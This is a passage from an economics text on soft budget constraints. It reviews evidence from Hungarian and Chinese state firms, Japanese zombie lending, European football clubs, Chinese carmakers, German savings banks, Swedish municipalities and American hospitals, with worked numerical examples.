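| Share of firms making a loss | 24.02% | 2.32% | 0.18% |
| Firms earning more than 30% on their assets | 168 | 68 | 8 |

Nearly a quarter of the firms lost money before the state stepped in, and about three firms in the whole country did afterwards. The state also took money from the most profitable firms. In industry, profits ranged from about −15 to 27 per cent of assets before the state stepped in, and from 0 to 12 per cent afterwards. The correlation between the two was almost exactly zero, so a factory's original profit did not help predict its final profit. On state farms the correlation was 0.73. Kornai and Matits suggest that these farms had partly adapted to the cooperatives and private plots around them, which did pursue profit.

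The profit bonuses introduced in 1968 had also lost their purpose. In several industries, loss-making firms paid their workers a "profit share" too, and its size depended on wages rather than profit.

Over five years the state liquidated or merged 6.5 per cent of firms, while more than 20 per cent had persistent original losses. But most of the firms that disappeared were not the ones losing money. Kornai and Matits compared their profitability in the year before they disappeared with that of surviving firms in the same industry, and found it higher in seven of nine comparisons. In engineering, the firms that disappeared had earned 30.5 per cent on their assets, against 17.4 per cent for the survivors.

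The state set many prices, so a well-run firm with a low official price could show a loss. Kornai and Matits warn that original profit does not measure efficiency. Their figures show that profit did not decide which firms survived. This looks like the selection effect in reverse, but it does not establish that the worse firms survived.

Selection can also work through growth, if better firms expand faster. Kornai and Matits conclude that investment did not depend on earlier profit either. That holds for original profit, whose correlations with investment all lay between −0.11 and −0.01. But for profit after redistribution, some correlations were as high as 0.30, which is too large to be due to chance with so many firms. Firms apparently invested somewhat more when they had more money left, but the state decided how much they kept.

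A Hungarian manager therefore had much more to fear from the ministry than from losses. Kornai and Matits conclude that good connections with the authorities mattered far more to a firm than how buyers received its products. Havasi (1984), a senior official of the ruling party, admitted in the speech *Development of Economic Control* that the government took income from successful firms and spent much of it on keeping uneconomic ones going. The government had announced stricter treatment in the late 1970s, but Kornai and Matits found no trace of it in the 1980 accounts. Stricter treatment did come eventually, and Kornai later reported that Hungarian subsidies had fallen from 12 per cent of GDP to under 3 per cent and that bankruptcies had jumped.

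### Chinese state firms and their managers

Hungarian accounts reveal what the state did with losses, but very little about where the losses came from. Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, looked for the sources in 681 Chinese firms between 1980 and 1994. Djankov and Murrell, in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition* (2002), a review of research on state and formerly state-owned firms, give the main results:

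- Without non-production workers, such as cleaners and political counsellors, the firms would have avoided 38 per cent of their losses.
- Bonuses above the official limits accounted for 39 per cent of losses.
- Without inefficient investment projects, the average profit margin would have been 2.3 per cent instead of −8.7 per cent.

Firms that were losing money did not cut back on any of the three. Li and Liang take this as a sign that the firms expected a rescue.

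The figure for workers is probably too high, because it assumes that cleaners contribute nothing to a factory. A firm might also keep people it does not need because the state requires it to preserve jobs. *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints* (Lixing Li, 2008) contrasts the view that this duty makes budgets soft with the view that state ownership does. If the duty is the cause, the subsidy pays for a task that the state has imposed, and selling the firm to private owners will not harden its budget while the task remains. The duty could explain the surplus workers, but it is a poor explanation for the bonuses, since these broke the state's own rules.

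The firms were safe, but their managers could lose their jobs. Djankov and Murrell describe a study of Chinese state firms by Groves and colleagues in which 11 per cent of the managers in office in 1980 still held their posts at the end of the decade. Retirement accounted for a quarter of the changes. In 14 per cent of the firms the authorities auctioned the manager's job, more often where results had been poor, and the winner had to put down a deposit that he or she could lose by failing. New managers raised output per worker by 16 per cent.

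The Chinese state kept the firms open but chose which managers stayed, so managers had reason to work even if their firm would never close. Dewatripont and Maskin doubted that a rescuer could credibly threaten to dismiss managers it might still need, but in China the replacements seem to have been good enough to make the threat credible. It is hard to tell how much the threat achieved by itself, because the reforms also gave managers more freedom and performance pay.

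Evidence from Central Europe is more mixed. In a sample of Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms, a new manager added 18.5 per cent to revenue growth in privatised firms but only 3.1 per cent in state firms, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. In another study, of Czech firms, a new manager added nearly the same amount to productivity growth in both groups, 4.2 per cent in privatised firms and 3.5 per cent in state firms.

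### What managers expected after socialism

After socialism ended, some firms lost state support while others kept it, so researchers could compare them. Djankov and Murrell pooled 31 analyses from 11 such studies. Firms with harder budgets had faster growth in sales or productivity. The pooled result for Eastern Europe is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the former Soviet Union is weaker, and only just reaches statistical significance once the better studies get more weight.

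Individual studies linked continued support to annual growth about 3 percentage points lower in Bulgaria and labour productivity growth 6 per cent lower in Russia. But the average correlation between hard budgets and performance, after allowing for other influences, was only 0.027 in Eastern Europe and 0.065 in the former Soviet Union. Even the larger figure accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in performance between firms. Either budget constraints mattered much less than everything else affecting these firms, or the researchers measured them badly.

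Djankov and Murrell think studies often measured soft budget constraints badly. A proper measure should record what managers expect to happen if the firm gets into trouble. Most studies used actual subsidies, bank loans or unpaid taxes instead. A manager who takes reckless risks for years before the first rescue would count as having a hard budget all that time. A profitable firm may get a subsidy because the state holds down the price of its product, and it would count as having a soft budget.

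Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000) came closest to a proper measure by surveying managers at 249 recently privatised firms in Mongolia, many of them still partly owned by the state. They asked managers to imagine a sudden fall in revenue that might force layoffs, and to rate from 0 to 10 how much of the lost revenue the government would make up. Nearly three quarters expected nothing, 13.6 per cent expected at least half, and 2.4 per cent expected all of it. Almost half expected some help where the central government still owned most of the firm. Anderson and colleagues estimate that privatisation cut the share of firms with soft budgets from 78 to 23 per cent.

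In the survey question, the imagined fall in revenue was due to "unfortunate market conditions". Managers might expect the government to help after bad luck but not after bad management, in which case the survey would overstate moral hazard. They may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they are counting on public money, which would lead the survey to understate it.

### Weak firms attract rescue

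A more serious problem with nearly all these comparisons is that poor performance leads to rescue, so rescued firms would look worse than others even if rescue did them no harm.

Some invented numbers show how large the illusion can be. Suppose that 50 sound firms grow by 4 per cent a year and 50 sick firms do not grow at all. The state rescues 40 of the sick ones, and this has no effect on their growth. The rescued firms then grow by 0 per cent on average, and the other 60 by

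$$\frac{50\cdot 4+10\cdot 0}{60}\approx 3.3\text{ per cent}.$$

A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that rescue reduces growth by 3.3 percentage points. If rescue had added 1 point, the rescued firms would still be 2.3 points behind. The differences reported from post-socialist countries are about this size.

Researchers try to correct for this, for instance by comparing firms that started out equally weak. Djankov and Murrell consider none of the corrections entirely satisfactory. When they gave more weight to the studies that handled the problem better, the pooled result weakened but did not disappear. This is some reassurance, though the weights were their own judgement.

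Researchers compared Romanian firms that lost money throughout 1991–1994 with firms that lost money at first and then recovered. The persistent losers received about 50 per cent more bank credit relative to their revenue, and shed fewer workers. The credit may have allowed them to avoid painful changes. They may also have been in worse industries, where effort would not have helped and the state banks' money was most needed.

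Between 1992 and 1994 the Romanian government offered workers at large loss-making firms a year's wages if they left. A rescuer that cares about people rather than firms might well choose this, since it supports the workers and lets the firm shrink. But compensating workers did not free the government from the pressure to cover the firms' losses. It kept financing the firms, and the scheme failed.

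### Japan's insolvent borrowers

Weakness can attract a rescue, so a rescued firm's weakness may not be the result of the rescue. Studying the healthy firms that compete with rescued ones reduces this problem, because they were not rescued themselves. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) does this for listed Japanese companies from 1981 to 2002.

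Japanese share prices fell by about 60 per cent within three years of their peak in 1989, and commercial land lost about half its value over the following decade. Many borrowers could no longer repay their banks. A bank that admitted this usually had to set aside 70 per cent of the loan as a reserve against losses, but at most 15 per cent if it restructured the loan on easier terms. Many banks were close to the legal minimum of capital, so the smaller reserve gave them a reason to restructure. The government also pressed banks to keep lending to smaller firms. Private banks rescued these borrowers to protect themselves, so the soft budget constraint did not require state ownership or much benevolence.

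Banks do not announce which loans are rescues. Caballero and colleagues therefore worked out the least interest that even an excellent borrower would have to pay:

$$R^*=r_sB_s+r_lB_l+r_bB_b.$$

Here $B_s$, $B_l$ and $B_b$ are a firm's short-term loans, long-term loans and bonds, and each $r$ is a very favourable interest rate for that kind of debt. A firm counted as a zombie in any year when it paid less interest than $R^*$. For example, a hypothetical firm that owes 60 in short-term loans at 2 per cent and 40 in long-term loans at 3 per cent should pay at least 2.4. If it pays 1.5, somebody is subsidising it. By the early 2000s, about 30 per cent of listed firms in the industries studied were zombies by this test, and they held about 15 per cent of assets.

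Zombie firms reduced the profits of healthy rivals by continuing to sell, which held prices down, and by keeping their workers, which held wages up. Caballero and colleagues' estimates imply that when zombies' share of an industry's assets rose by 10 percentage points, healthy firms' yearly investment fell by an amount equal to about 2.3 per cent of their capital, and their workforce growth fell by about 0.7 percentage points.

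Industry decline could explain some of this, since it would both create zombies and discourage investment. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year. A decline should hit both, but the healthy firms should cope better. Instead, the healthy firms cut their investment more, by about 0.9 per cent of capital for each 10-point rise. The corresponding result for jobs is less certain, and could be due to chance once they allow for each firm's sales growth. A similar analysis of investment by American firms found no effect, so the method does not produce one automatically.

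Over ten years, a typical healthy firm in wholesale trade missed out on investment worth 43 per cent of its capital, or more than three and a half years of normal investment. The more cautious estimate is 17 per cent.

Paying low interest is an imperfect sign that a firm ought to close. Peek and Chakraborty, in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, point out that some so-called zombies may have been productive firms with too much debt, and that new loans could have helped them invest or restructure. Rescuing such firms would be worthwhile, but it would still harm their rivals, because a subsidised competitor holds down prices whether or not it is well run.

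Selection among Japanese firms worsened. Caballero and colleagues cite research which found that in many industries the firms that left were more productive than those that stayed, much as Hungary's more profitable firms were more likely to disappear. Selection continued among small firms, where, according to another study they cite, poor performers still paid higher interest and were more likely to fail, perhaps because a small default did little harm to a bank's accounts.

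Subsidies gave a zombie firm's managers less reason to fear losses but gave its healthy rivals more, since the rivals faced the same low prices and high wages without help. As zombies became more common in an industry, the productivity gap between them and the healthy firms widened. In Caballero and colleagues' model, the gap widens because a firm without a subsidy has to be more productive than before to stay in business.

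### Why rescue can make rivalry fiercer

Organisations in European football and Chinese car manufacturing compete fiercely even when they can count on being rescued. Hungarian managers, by contrast, competed for the ministry's favour more than for customers.

An invented contest shows how this is possible. Two clubs want a place worth $V$ to whichever gets it. Each spends $x$ on players, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rescuer covers part of the bill, so that each club bears only a share $s$ of what it spends. The first club chooses $x_1$ to maximise

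$$V\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}-s\,x_1,$$

and the second does the same for $x_2$. When neither can gain by changing its mind, both spend

$$x=\frac{V}{4s}.$$

Suppose two clubs compete for a place worth 80. If they pay all their own bills, each spends 20. If a rescuer covers half, each spends 40. Either way, each club has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 20 after its own costs. The rescuer pays 40 in total, all of which goes to the players.

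Covering losses therefore intensifies the rivalry, as long as the winner keeps the prize. If the authorities take nine tenths of the winner's gain, $V$ falls to 8, and the two clubs spend only 4 each even with half their bills covered. The Hungarian state both covered the losses of weak firms and taxed away the profits of strong ones. The taxes may have done more than the bailouts to end rivalry among its firms.

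Rivalry makes the clubs try hard to win, but a weaker threat of failure gives them less reason to care what winning costs.

### European football clubs

European football clubs have run deficits and piled up debt for decades, yet very few go out of business. Storm (2010), in *Professional Team Sports Clubs*, compares them with the large firms of socialist economies, which were also too important to the people around them to be allowed to fail. Supporters will not simply switch to a rival, and a town would lose part of its identity without its club, so a wealthy owner, a council or patient creditors usually rescue the club.

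A rescuer can keep a club in business, but the club's place in the table still depends on its results. Most European leagues relegate their lowest clubs each season and replace them with the best clubs from the division below. A club that counts on surviving can therefore still fear relegation, which would reduce its income and prestige. *Profit maximization, win optimization and soft budget constraints in professional team sports* (Nielsen and Storm, 2017) connects soft budgets with clubs that aim to win matches rather than make money. Overspending is sensible for such a club. *Soft budget constraints and institutional logics in European football* (Bertheussen and Solberg, 2022) describes this behavior as individually rational but collectively irrational, as in the invented contest where the clubs' extra spending cancels out.

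Selection in football therefore continues without closures. Every year, places in the top division and the income that comes with them move from worse teams to better ones. But the league table doesn't account for what a team cost. A badly managed club with a generous owner can finish above a well-managed club without one, so selection favours good results on the pitch rather than good use of money.

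Not everyone accepts that football's budgets are soft. Szymanski (2022), in *Is there evidence of softness in the budget constraint in football?*, finds that the record of insolvencies among English clubs does not fit the theory, and prefers to explain them by bad luck combined with relegation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a club earns 100 in the top division and 50 in the one below, and has promised its players 80. If its chance of relegation is 30 per cent, it makes

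$$0.7\cdot 20-0.3\cdot 30=5$$

on average, so the plan is a reasonable one for a club that expects no help. But if the club has no reserves and goes down, it is insolvent. Several unlucky clubs every year could look like an industry of reckless ones.

When an English football club becomes insolvent, a new company usually takes it over and the team carries on playing under the same name, but the old owner who decided to overspend loses the investment, and creditors lose some of their money. The club's survival therefore does not show whether the old owner had a soft budget constraint. That depends, as Kornai insisted, on what the owner expected beforehand. Persistent planned deficits would suggest that the owner expected help, but they are ambiguous in football, because a rich owner may cover a loss every year simply for the pleasure of owning a club.

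Storm (2012), in *The need for regulating professional soccer in Europe*, argued that only central rules covering all leagues could harden clubs' budget constraints, and backed the "financial fair play" programme that UEFA, European football's governing body, was then introducing. In 2022 UEFA replaced it with rules that, from the 2025–26 season, limit spending on players' and coaches' wages, transfers and agents' fees to 70 per cent of revenue for clubs in its competitions. England's Premier League sets its own limits on losses, and in the 2023–24 season it deducted points from Everton and Nottingham Forest for exceeding them.

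A points deduction is a clever penalty for a club that nobody will allow to close, because the club still fears losing points. The league also loses little by imposing it, whereas closing a club would punish the supporters and leave a gap in the fixtures. Tying the spending limit to revenue has a drawback, because it lets the highest-earning clubs go on spending most, so a small club with good ideas and a willing investor may find it harder to catch up.

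### Chinese electric cars and solar panels

Football clubs have many rescuers with different motives, but in China's car and solar industries the typical rescuer is a local government that wants to keep its own factory. ChinaTalk's *China's 'dying' companies* describes the rescue of LDK Solar, the biggest taxpayer in the city of Xinyu. By 2013 the company had about 10,000 workers, $2.8 billion in debt and nine consecutive quarterly losses. The local government helped it get another $327 million from national banks, in negotiations that a local banking insider described as coercive.

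A city may rescue a failing firm that a national government would let close. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city would lose jobs and taxes worth 5 if its factory closed, and that keeping it open costs the city 3. The factory's low prices also make rival manufacturers in other cities lose 4 more than buyers gain. The city compares 5 with 3 and pays. A national government that cared about everyone would add the two costs, compare 5 with 7 and, if it could bring itself to refuse the rescue, let the factory close.

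In Qian and Roland's model, competition between regions hardens budgets only if nobody tops up a region's funds. At LDK the money came from national banks, so the city could keep its factory at other people's expense.

In China, carmakers with this kind of support have fought a long price war. Zhai (2026), in *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China's Export Chaos*, blames local protectionism for the price war and for the trouble Chinese carmakers then cause abroad. The article is a commentary rather than a study, but its argument fits the invented contest. Local governments want output, jobs and tax revenue, so a carmaker can survive without profits more easily than without sales, because it risks losing its support if it loses market share. Much of the rescuers' money goes to car buyers, including foreign ones, whereas in football it goes to players. China exported 5.1 million vehicles in the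 first half of 2026, 65 per cent more than a year earlier.

By July 2026 carmakers were earning about 1,500 yuan on a car that sold for 100,000, according to industry association figures in Ren (2026), *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers' profit margins, price war plans*. This average margin of 1.5 per cent is thin but positive, though the weakest firms could still have been making large losses.

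Selling below cost would not prove that a firm expected a rescue either, because a firm with no hope of help would also do it for a while. Suppose a car needs 90,000 yuan of parts and labour, and its share of the cost of the factory and the design is another 20,000. A maker with an idle factory is 10,000 yuan better off selling the car for 100,000 than not selling it, although the full cost is 110,000. But that price does not cover the full cost of the factory and the design, so a carmaker that keeps charging it and still builds another factory is probably getting money from somebody else. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, since a price war creates the losses that lead local governments to rescue firms.

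China's central government has been campaigning against what it calls "involution", meaning ruinous competition in which everybody works harder and nobody gains. In 2025, 17 carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. Carmakers can make suppliers finance price cuts by paying them late, much as firms after socialism survived by not paying their bills. *“价格战”危害甚大* ("Price wars do great harm", 2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, adds that the industry association has since published the first Chinese rules for calculating the cost of a complete car.

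The campaign grew more detailed in the autumn of 2026. At the start of September, three regulators told carmakers to avoid sharp price swings abroad (Yu Cong, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*, 2026). Later that month, the national planning agency and the market regulator published a single method for deciding whether a manufacturer in any industry is illegally dumping goods at low prices (Yu Hairong, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*, 2026). On 15 October, four government departments called in more than 30 carmakers, urged them again to resist "irrational competition", and demanded stricter testing of new designs (People's Daily, *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety*, 2026). Officials were still making this appeal more than a year after the 60-day promise, which suggests that the earlier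 measures had not been enough.

Selection among carmakers has weakened but not stopped, because local support delays closures while customers can still switch to better cars. In July 2026 the business news site Wallstreetcn reported that the ten largest carmakers had taken 80 per cent of the market and that the smaller brands had little time left. Some of those ten may owe their position to generous backers rather than better engineering, so concentration alone does not prove that the better carmakers are winning.

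The effect of rules against below-cost selling on which firms survive depends on whose costs the rules use. Suppose one maker can build a car for 80,000 yuan and another needs 100,000 for the same car. If neither may sell below its own cost, the first can charge 85,000 and take the second's customers. If neither may sell below the industry average of 90,000, the first has to charge at least that much. The second can then match it at 90,000 and have its local government cover the loss of 10,000 on each car, so a rule meant to prevent ruinous competition protects the firm that ought to shrink.

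## Natural experiments in which protection was added or withdrawn

Weak firms are more likely to be rescued, so comparing rescued firms with others is misleading. This problem is much smaller when a court or government changes the protection of a whole group of organisations for reasons unrelated to their performance. Economists call this a natural experiment.

Other things may change at the same time, so researchers often follow a second group that the decision did not cover and subtract its change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protected banks lose 5 of every 100 euros they lend before a court ends their protection and 4 afterwards, while other banks lose 3 before and 3.5 afterwards. The estimated effect is

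$$(4-5)-(3.5-3)=-1.5.$$

This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the decision and the decision had no effect on the second group. Competitors may not meet the second condition, because what happens to one affects its rivals.

### German savings banks

Until 2001 German savings banks could not become insolvent, because the state guaranteed their debts and was legally required to give them enough money to keep operating. Local governments own these banks, each of which serves its own area. Commercial banks complained that the state support was unfair competition, and the European Union took the matter to court. A decision in July 2001 ended the guarantees in stages. They continued to cover existing debts, as well as debts taken on before July 2005 and due by the end of 2015.

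Ending a guarantee does not always make a bank more careful. Suppose a bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 and an even chance of ruin, which would wipe out its future profits. Without a guarantee, watchful creditors take 4 of the gain as extra interest, and future profits are worth 8, so the bank expects $\tfrac12\cdot 6-\tfrac12\cdot 8=-1$. With a guarantee, creditors charge nothing extra, but cheap borrowing raises future profits to 12, so the bank expects $\tfrac12\cdot 10-\tfrac12\cdot 12=-1$, and the two effects cancel out. A guarantee encourages gambling if creditors are more watchful than this, and discourages it if they are less watchful. Both effects are realistic, since Hainz, who studies the same decision at the larger Landesbanken, notes that losing the guarantee reduced the value of their business and made borrowing more expensive.

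*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) found that the savings banks became more careful. It used the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006 to score each customer's financial health. After the decision, the average score was 7.7 per cent better and the average loan was 17.5 per cent smaller. Customers also paid 0.88 percentage points more interest above the risk-free rate, although they were safer. An earlier version of the paper has nearly the same figures for risk and loan size but only 0.46 points for interest, so the size of the effect on interest is less certain.

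The banks became stricter mainly in choosing new customers. The score rose by 0.49 among new customers and by 0.13 among existing ones, from an overall average of about 2.4. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which should have made borrowers look worse, so a stronger economy does not explain the improvement. The banks also changed their lending while they could still borrow with a guarantee, which suggests they were reacting to what they expected later.

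Banks with riskier customers before 2001 improved by 0.29, compared with 0.08 for the others. Gropp and colleagues take this as further evidence that the guarantee caused the risk-taking. But banks that had unusually risky customers in the late 1990s might have moved back towards the average anyway.

They also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks. At savings banks, the typical year-to-year variation in the return on assets fell from 0.23 to 0.16 percentage points, while at the other banks it rose from 0.14 to 0.29. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of −0.22 percentage points, but about two thirds of that comes from the rise at the other banks. If savings banks turned away risky customers who then went to the other banks, the comparison counts those customers twice, once when they leave and once when they arrive.

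In the 12 weeks after the decision, investors demanded 0.51 percentage points above the risk-free rate on savings banks' bonds, up from 0.45. Gropp and colleagues see this as a sign that investors had begun to worry about default. The result is odd because these bonds already existed and so kept their guarantee.

After the decision, regional funds still supported savings banks in difficulty, so the banks' budgets were not completely hard. The funds began to charge riskier banks more in 2006, but the banks' lending had already changed by 2003.

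Less risk may not be better for everyone. Savings banks have a legal duty to give local households and firms easy access to credit, and some of the businesses they turned away may have deserved a loan.

### The rivals of protected banks

In theory, ending the savings banks' protection should have made their rivals more careful too. Hakenes and Schnabel argue in *Banks without Parachutes* that a protected bank expands and competes harder for deposits, so unprotected banks earn less. A bank with smaller future profits has less to lose by gambling. Suppose an unprotected bank faces the gamble described above and its creditors do not notice the risk. If its future profits are worth 12, the bank expects to lose 1 by gambling. If a protected rival cuts those profits to 8, the bank expects to gain 1.

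Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested this on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries. They estimated each bank's chance of rescue, $p_i$, mainly from the ratings that the agency Fitch gives for the likelihood of outside support. Publicly owned banks counted as certain to be rescued, and private banks without a rating as certain not to be. If $s_i$ is a bank's share of its country's banking assets, then bank $k$'s exposure to protected rivals is

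$$X_k=\sum_{i\neq k}p_i s_i.$$

For example, suppose a country has three banks that hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of bank assets and have rescue chances of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The smallest bank's exposure is $0.5\cdot 1+0.3\cdot 0.5=0.65$, and the largest bank's is 0.15.

When a bank's exposure was 10 percentage points higher, its problem loans were higher by 0.56 per cent of assets (the average was 2.82 per cent), and its capital to absorb losses was lower by 1.1 per cent of assets. Exposed banks also earned lower interest margins, as the theory predicts.

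This is not a natural experiment, because all the data are from 2003 and nobody changed the protection. Countries with many protected banks may differ from others in ways that also affect risk. Their governments may have promised support because their banks were weak.

Gropp and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing banks within the same country. The link with problem loans remained about as strong, while the link with capital could now be due to chance. But a country's total protection, $E=\sum_i p_i s_i$, is the same for all its banks, so that

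$$X_k=E-p_k s_k.$$

Within a country, a bank's exposure therefore depends only on its own size and protection. Large protected banks have low exposure, and all other banks have high exposure. It is hard to tell from such a comparison whether protection makes the small banks riskier or the large ones safer, even though Gropp and colleagues allowed for size and protection separately.

The German natural experiment is a more direct test, and it seems to contradict the theory. Rivals' returns became more volatile after savings banks lost their guarantee and raised their interest rates, whereas under the theory the rivals should have become more profitable and more cautious. The recession and the arrival of customers whom savings banks had rejected could both have hidden the predicted effect. The evidence that protecting one competitor makes its rivals take more risks is therefore suggestive at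 best.

Gropp and colleagues found no sign that protection made the protected banks themselves take more risks, unless they were publicly owned. The German savings banks were publicly owned, so the two studies agree on this point. Ownership may matter because a private bank's owners can still lose their future profits in a rescue, whereas a savings bank that could not become insolvent faced no such loss.

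### Swedish municipalities

Between 1979 and 1992 the Swedish central government gave local governments 1,408 discretionary grants. Municipalities could therefore see that help was available and judge their own chances of getting it. In *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2010) used these grants to study the rescuer's commitment problem and found that, on average, a municipality that went from a hard to a soft budget constraint increased its debt by more than 20 per cent.

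Pettersson-Lidbom had to infer what local politicians expected. The government also chose who got the grants, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expecting help from the effect of the troubles that led to the help. More debt is not always wasteful either, since a municipality might borrow to build a school it needs.

Another Swedish programme required municipalities to cut costs and balance their budgets before they received any money. The government gave these grants to 36 municipalities in financial trouble and rejected another 23 applicants, according to *Assist or desist?* (2013). In *Assist or Desist?*, Dietrichson and Ellegård (2012) compared the costs and surpluses of the 36 over a decade with those of municipalities that had been on a similar path. The grants did not weaken financial discipline and may have strengthened it. *Assist or desist?* (2013) adds that the 36 did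 better on average than the rejected applicants, although those applicants could have learned from the rejection that their budget constraints were hard.

The condition changes what a municipality gains by being careless. Buchanan's Samaritan gives in to an idle recipient, but the Swedish municipalities had to do the work before getting help, and the rejections showed that applying was not enough. The rule still works only if the government refuses those who don't meet the condition.

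The government may have chosen municipalities that were about to improve anyway. Matching each one with others that had a similar history reduces this problem, but cannot remove differences that do not appear in the accounts, such as a determined new mayor.

The comparison also misses any effect on the whole country. In an invented example, learning about the programme makes every municipality spend 2 per cent more, and the condition makes the 36 recipients spend 3 per cent less. The recipients then spend 1 per cent less than before and 3 per cent less than their comparison group. The programme looks like a success, even though municipalities outside it have become more careless. The effect on those municipalities would matter most to a rescuer worried about its reputation.

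### American hospitals

Financial discipline in hospitals may harm patients. In 1990, Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, paid hospitals less than the cost of treatment. That year California began making large extra payments to hospitals where Medicaid and uninsured patients accounted for at least 25 per cent of costs. A hospital just below that threshold could gain about $3 million in the following year by attracting a few more poor patients.

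In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) followed 397 Californian hospitals from before the change until 1995. Private hospitals, including non-profit ones, sought Medicaid patients, who had become profitable, but public hospitals did not respond. The public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from 42.5 to 29.3 per cent in five years, while their share of uninsured patients, for whom the programme paid nothing extra, rose from 37.6 to 48 per cent.

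Public hospitals had little reason to compete for the money because they could not keep it. Local governments cut their own subsidies by about $100 for every $100 the hospitals received. Duggan calls this a soft budget constraint, but the study tests whether an owner takes the gains from success rather than whether it covers losses. Owners often do both, as they did in Hungary.

County governments had also helped pay for the programme, and the federal government matched their contributions dollar for dollar. Some of the money they took back had therefore been their own, which makes the cuts look less like seizing a hospital's earnings. Owners also do not always take all the extra money. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act* (2019), much of a later federal expansion of Medicaid in California also replaced local spending, but hospitals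 still became more profitable, and government hospitals gained most.

Private hospitals could keep the money, but they did not spend it on better care. Non-profit hospitals added about $85 of every $100 to their net worth, almost all of it as financial assets, and for-profit hospitals did much the same. Infant mortality fell no faster in areas where more Medicaid births had moved to private hospitals. Duggan looked at infants because they were the patients most likely to benefit, but other patients might have gained in ways these figures do not measure.

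*The effect of soft budget constraints on access and quality* (Shen and Eggleston, 2009) cites research by Baicker and Staiger on similar payments to hospitals in the United States. State and local governments diverted much of the money, but the part that hospitals spent on patients as intended reduced deaths among infants and people with heart attacks.

Shen and Eggleston explain how a hard budget might harm patients. A contract cannot specify everything that matters in a hospital, such as how carefully staff prevent infections. If $B_0$ is the agreed quality, $b(e)$ the damage from cost-cutting effort $e$, and $\beta(i)$ the benefit from effort $i$ to improve care, then actual quality is

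$$B=B_0-b(e)+\beta(i).$$

A manager who expects a rescue puts less effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Suppose that under a hard budget, cost-cutting lowers quality by 6 units and improvements raise it by 4, while under a soft budget the figures are 2 and 3. Quality is then 2 units below the agreed level under the hard budget and 1 unit above it under the soft one. If cost-cutting lowered quality by only 1 unit under either budget, the hard budget would be better for patients.

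To find out which effect is larger, Shen and Eggleston predicted each American hospital's risk of closure from its finances, size and surroundings, and treated a low risk as a soft budget constraint. In any year, the fifth of hospitals with the softest budgets were 43 to 48 per cent less likely than the fifth with the hardest to close an emergency department, an HIV/AIDS service or a service for drug and alcohol problems. Elderly heart attack patients treated at these hospitals were also about 1 percentage point less likely to die, both within 30 days and within a year.

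This measure of softness has a serious flaw, since a hospital may be unlikely to close either because somebody will rescue it or because it is large and well run and will never need a rescue. The "softest" hospitals earned an average profit margin of 3 per cent, while the "hardest" lost 11 per cent. Yet by Kornai's definition, a profitable hospital that does not count on help has a hard budget. Shen and Eggleston show that their measure is not simply profit, since the hospitals with the highest margins were more likely than those with the lowest to close most of these services. But the measure could still reflect other strengths, such as better doctors, and the study is not a natural experiment.

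Changes in Medicare, the public insurance for elderly people, provide better evidence of harm because hospitals did not choose them. Medicare switched from reimbursing hospitals for their costs to paying them amounts fixed in advance. Shen and Eggleston report that studies of this switch generally found worse outcomes for patients, while studies of the across-the-board payment cuts in 1997 found little or no effect.

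Incentives may explain the difference. Under the old system, a hospital that spent $100 less on a patient received $100 less from Medicare. With a fixed payment, it kept the $100, so it had a new reason to economise on care. The 1997 cuts reduced hospitals' income but did not change what they gained by economising. A benevolent overseer that hardens a budget should therefore consider what managers can cut as well as how much money they lose.

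*Soft Budget Constraints and Ownership* finds that among hospitals with similar budget constraints, for-profit ones dropped unprofitable services more often and had higher mortality. In Shen and Eggleston's figures, government hospitals also had higher mortality than private non-profit ones.

### Protecting founders instead of firms

A government can also protect the people who run an organisation without protecting the organisation itself. Suppose it lets unemployed people who start a firm keep their benefits if the firm fails, as France has done. Imagine a woman who would receive 10 in benefits if she stayed unemployed. If she starts a firm, success is worth 25 to her. Her chance of success is 30 per cent with little effort and 50 per cent with real effort, which costs her 4. Her expected results are:

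| | Stays unemployed | Starts a firm, little effort | Starts a firm, real effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a firm ends her benefits | 10 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Her benefits return if the firm fails | 10 | 14.5 | 13.5 |

She starts the firm only if she has protection, and the government then pays her 7 on average instead of 10. But she makes less effort than she would if she had to run the firm without protection, so protecting a person can weaken the incentive to avoid failure, just as protecting a firm does.

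The size of this effect depends on how much she stands to win. If success were worth 40, she would start the firm and work hard under either rule, because even with protection, real effort would bring her 21 and little effort only 19. The government would then pay her 5 on average without changing what she does.

The selection effect, by contrast, can become stronger. Suppose she eventually sees that the firm will never earn her more than 6 a year. She would keep it going if closing it left her with nothing, but would close it if doing so restored benefits of 10 a year. Rescuing the firm would have the opposite effect, because it would let her carry on.

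An unemployed founder whose firm fails only gets back what she would have received anyway, so she gains nothing by starting a firm she knows is hopeless. In the earlier example, by contrast, compensating the managers of liquidated projects attracted every poor project because managers with hopeless projects ended up better off than if they had never applied. Protecting people is therefore safer if failure leaves them no better off than if they had never tried.

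Lenient personal bankruptcy laws protect founders by cancelling debts they cannot repay. Lenders bear the loss, so they may charge more interest or refuse to lend. This discourages reckless projects but may also shut out people with good ideas and no savings.

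## Case histories of rescues refused and granted

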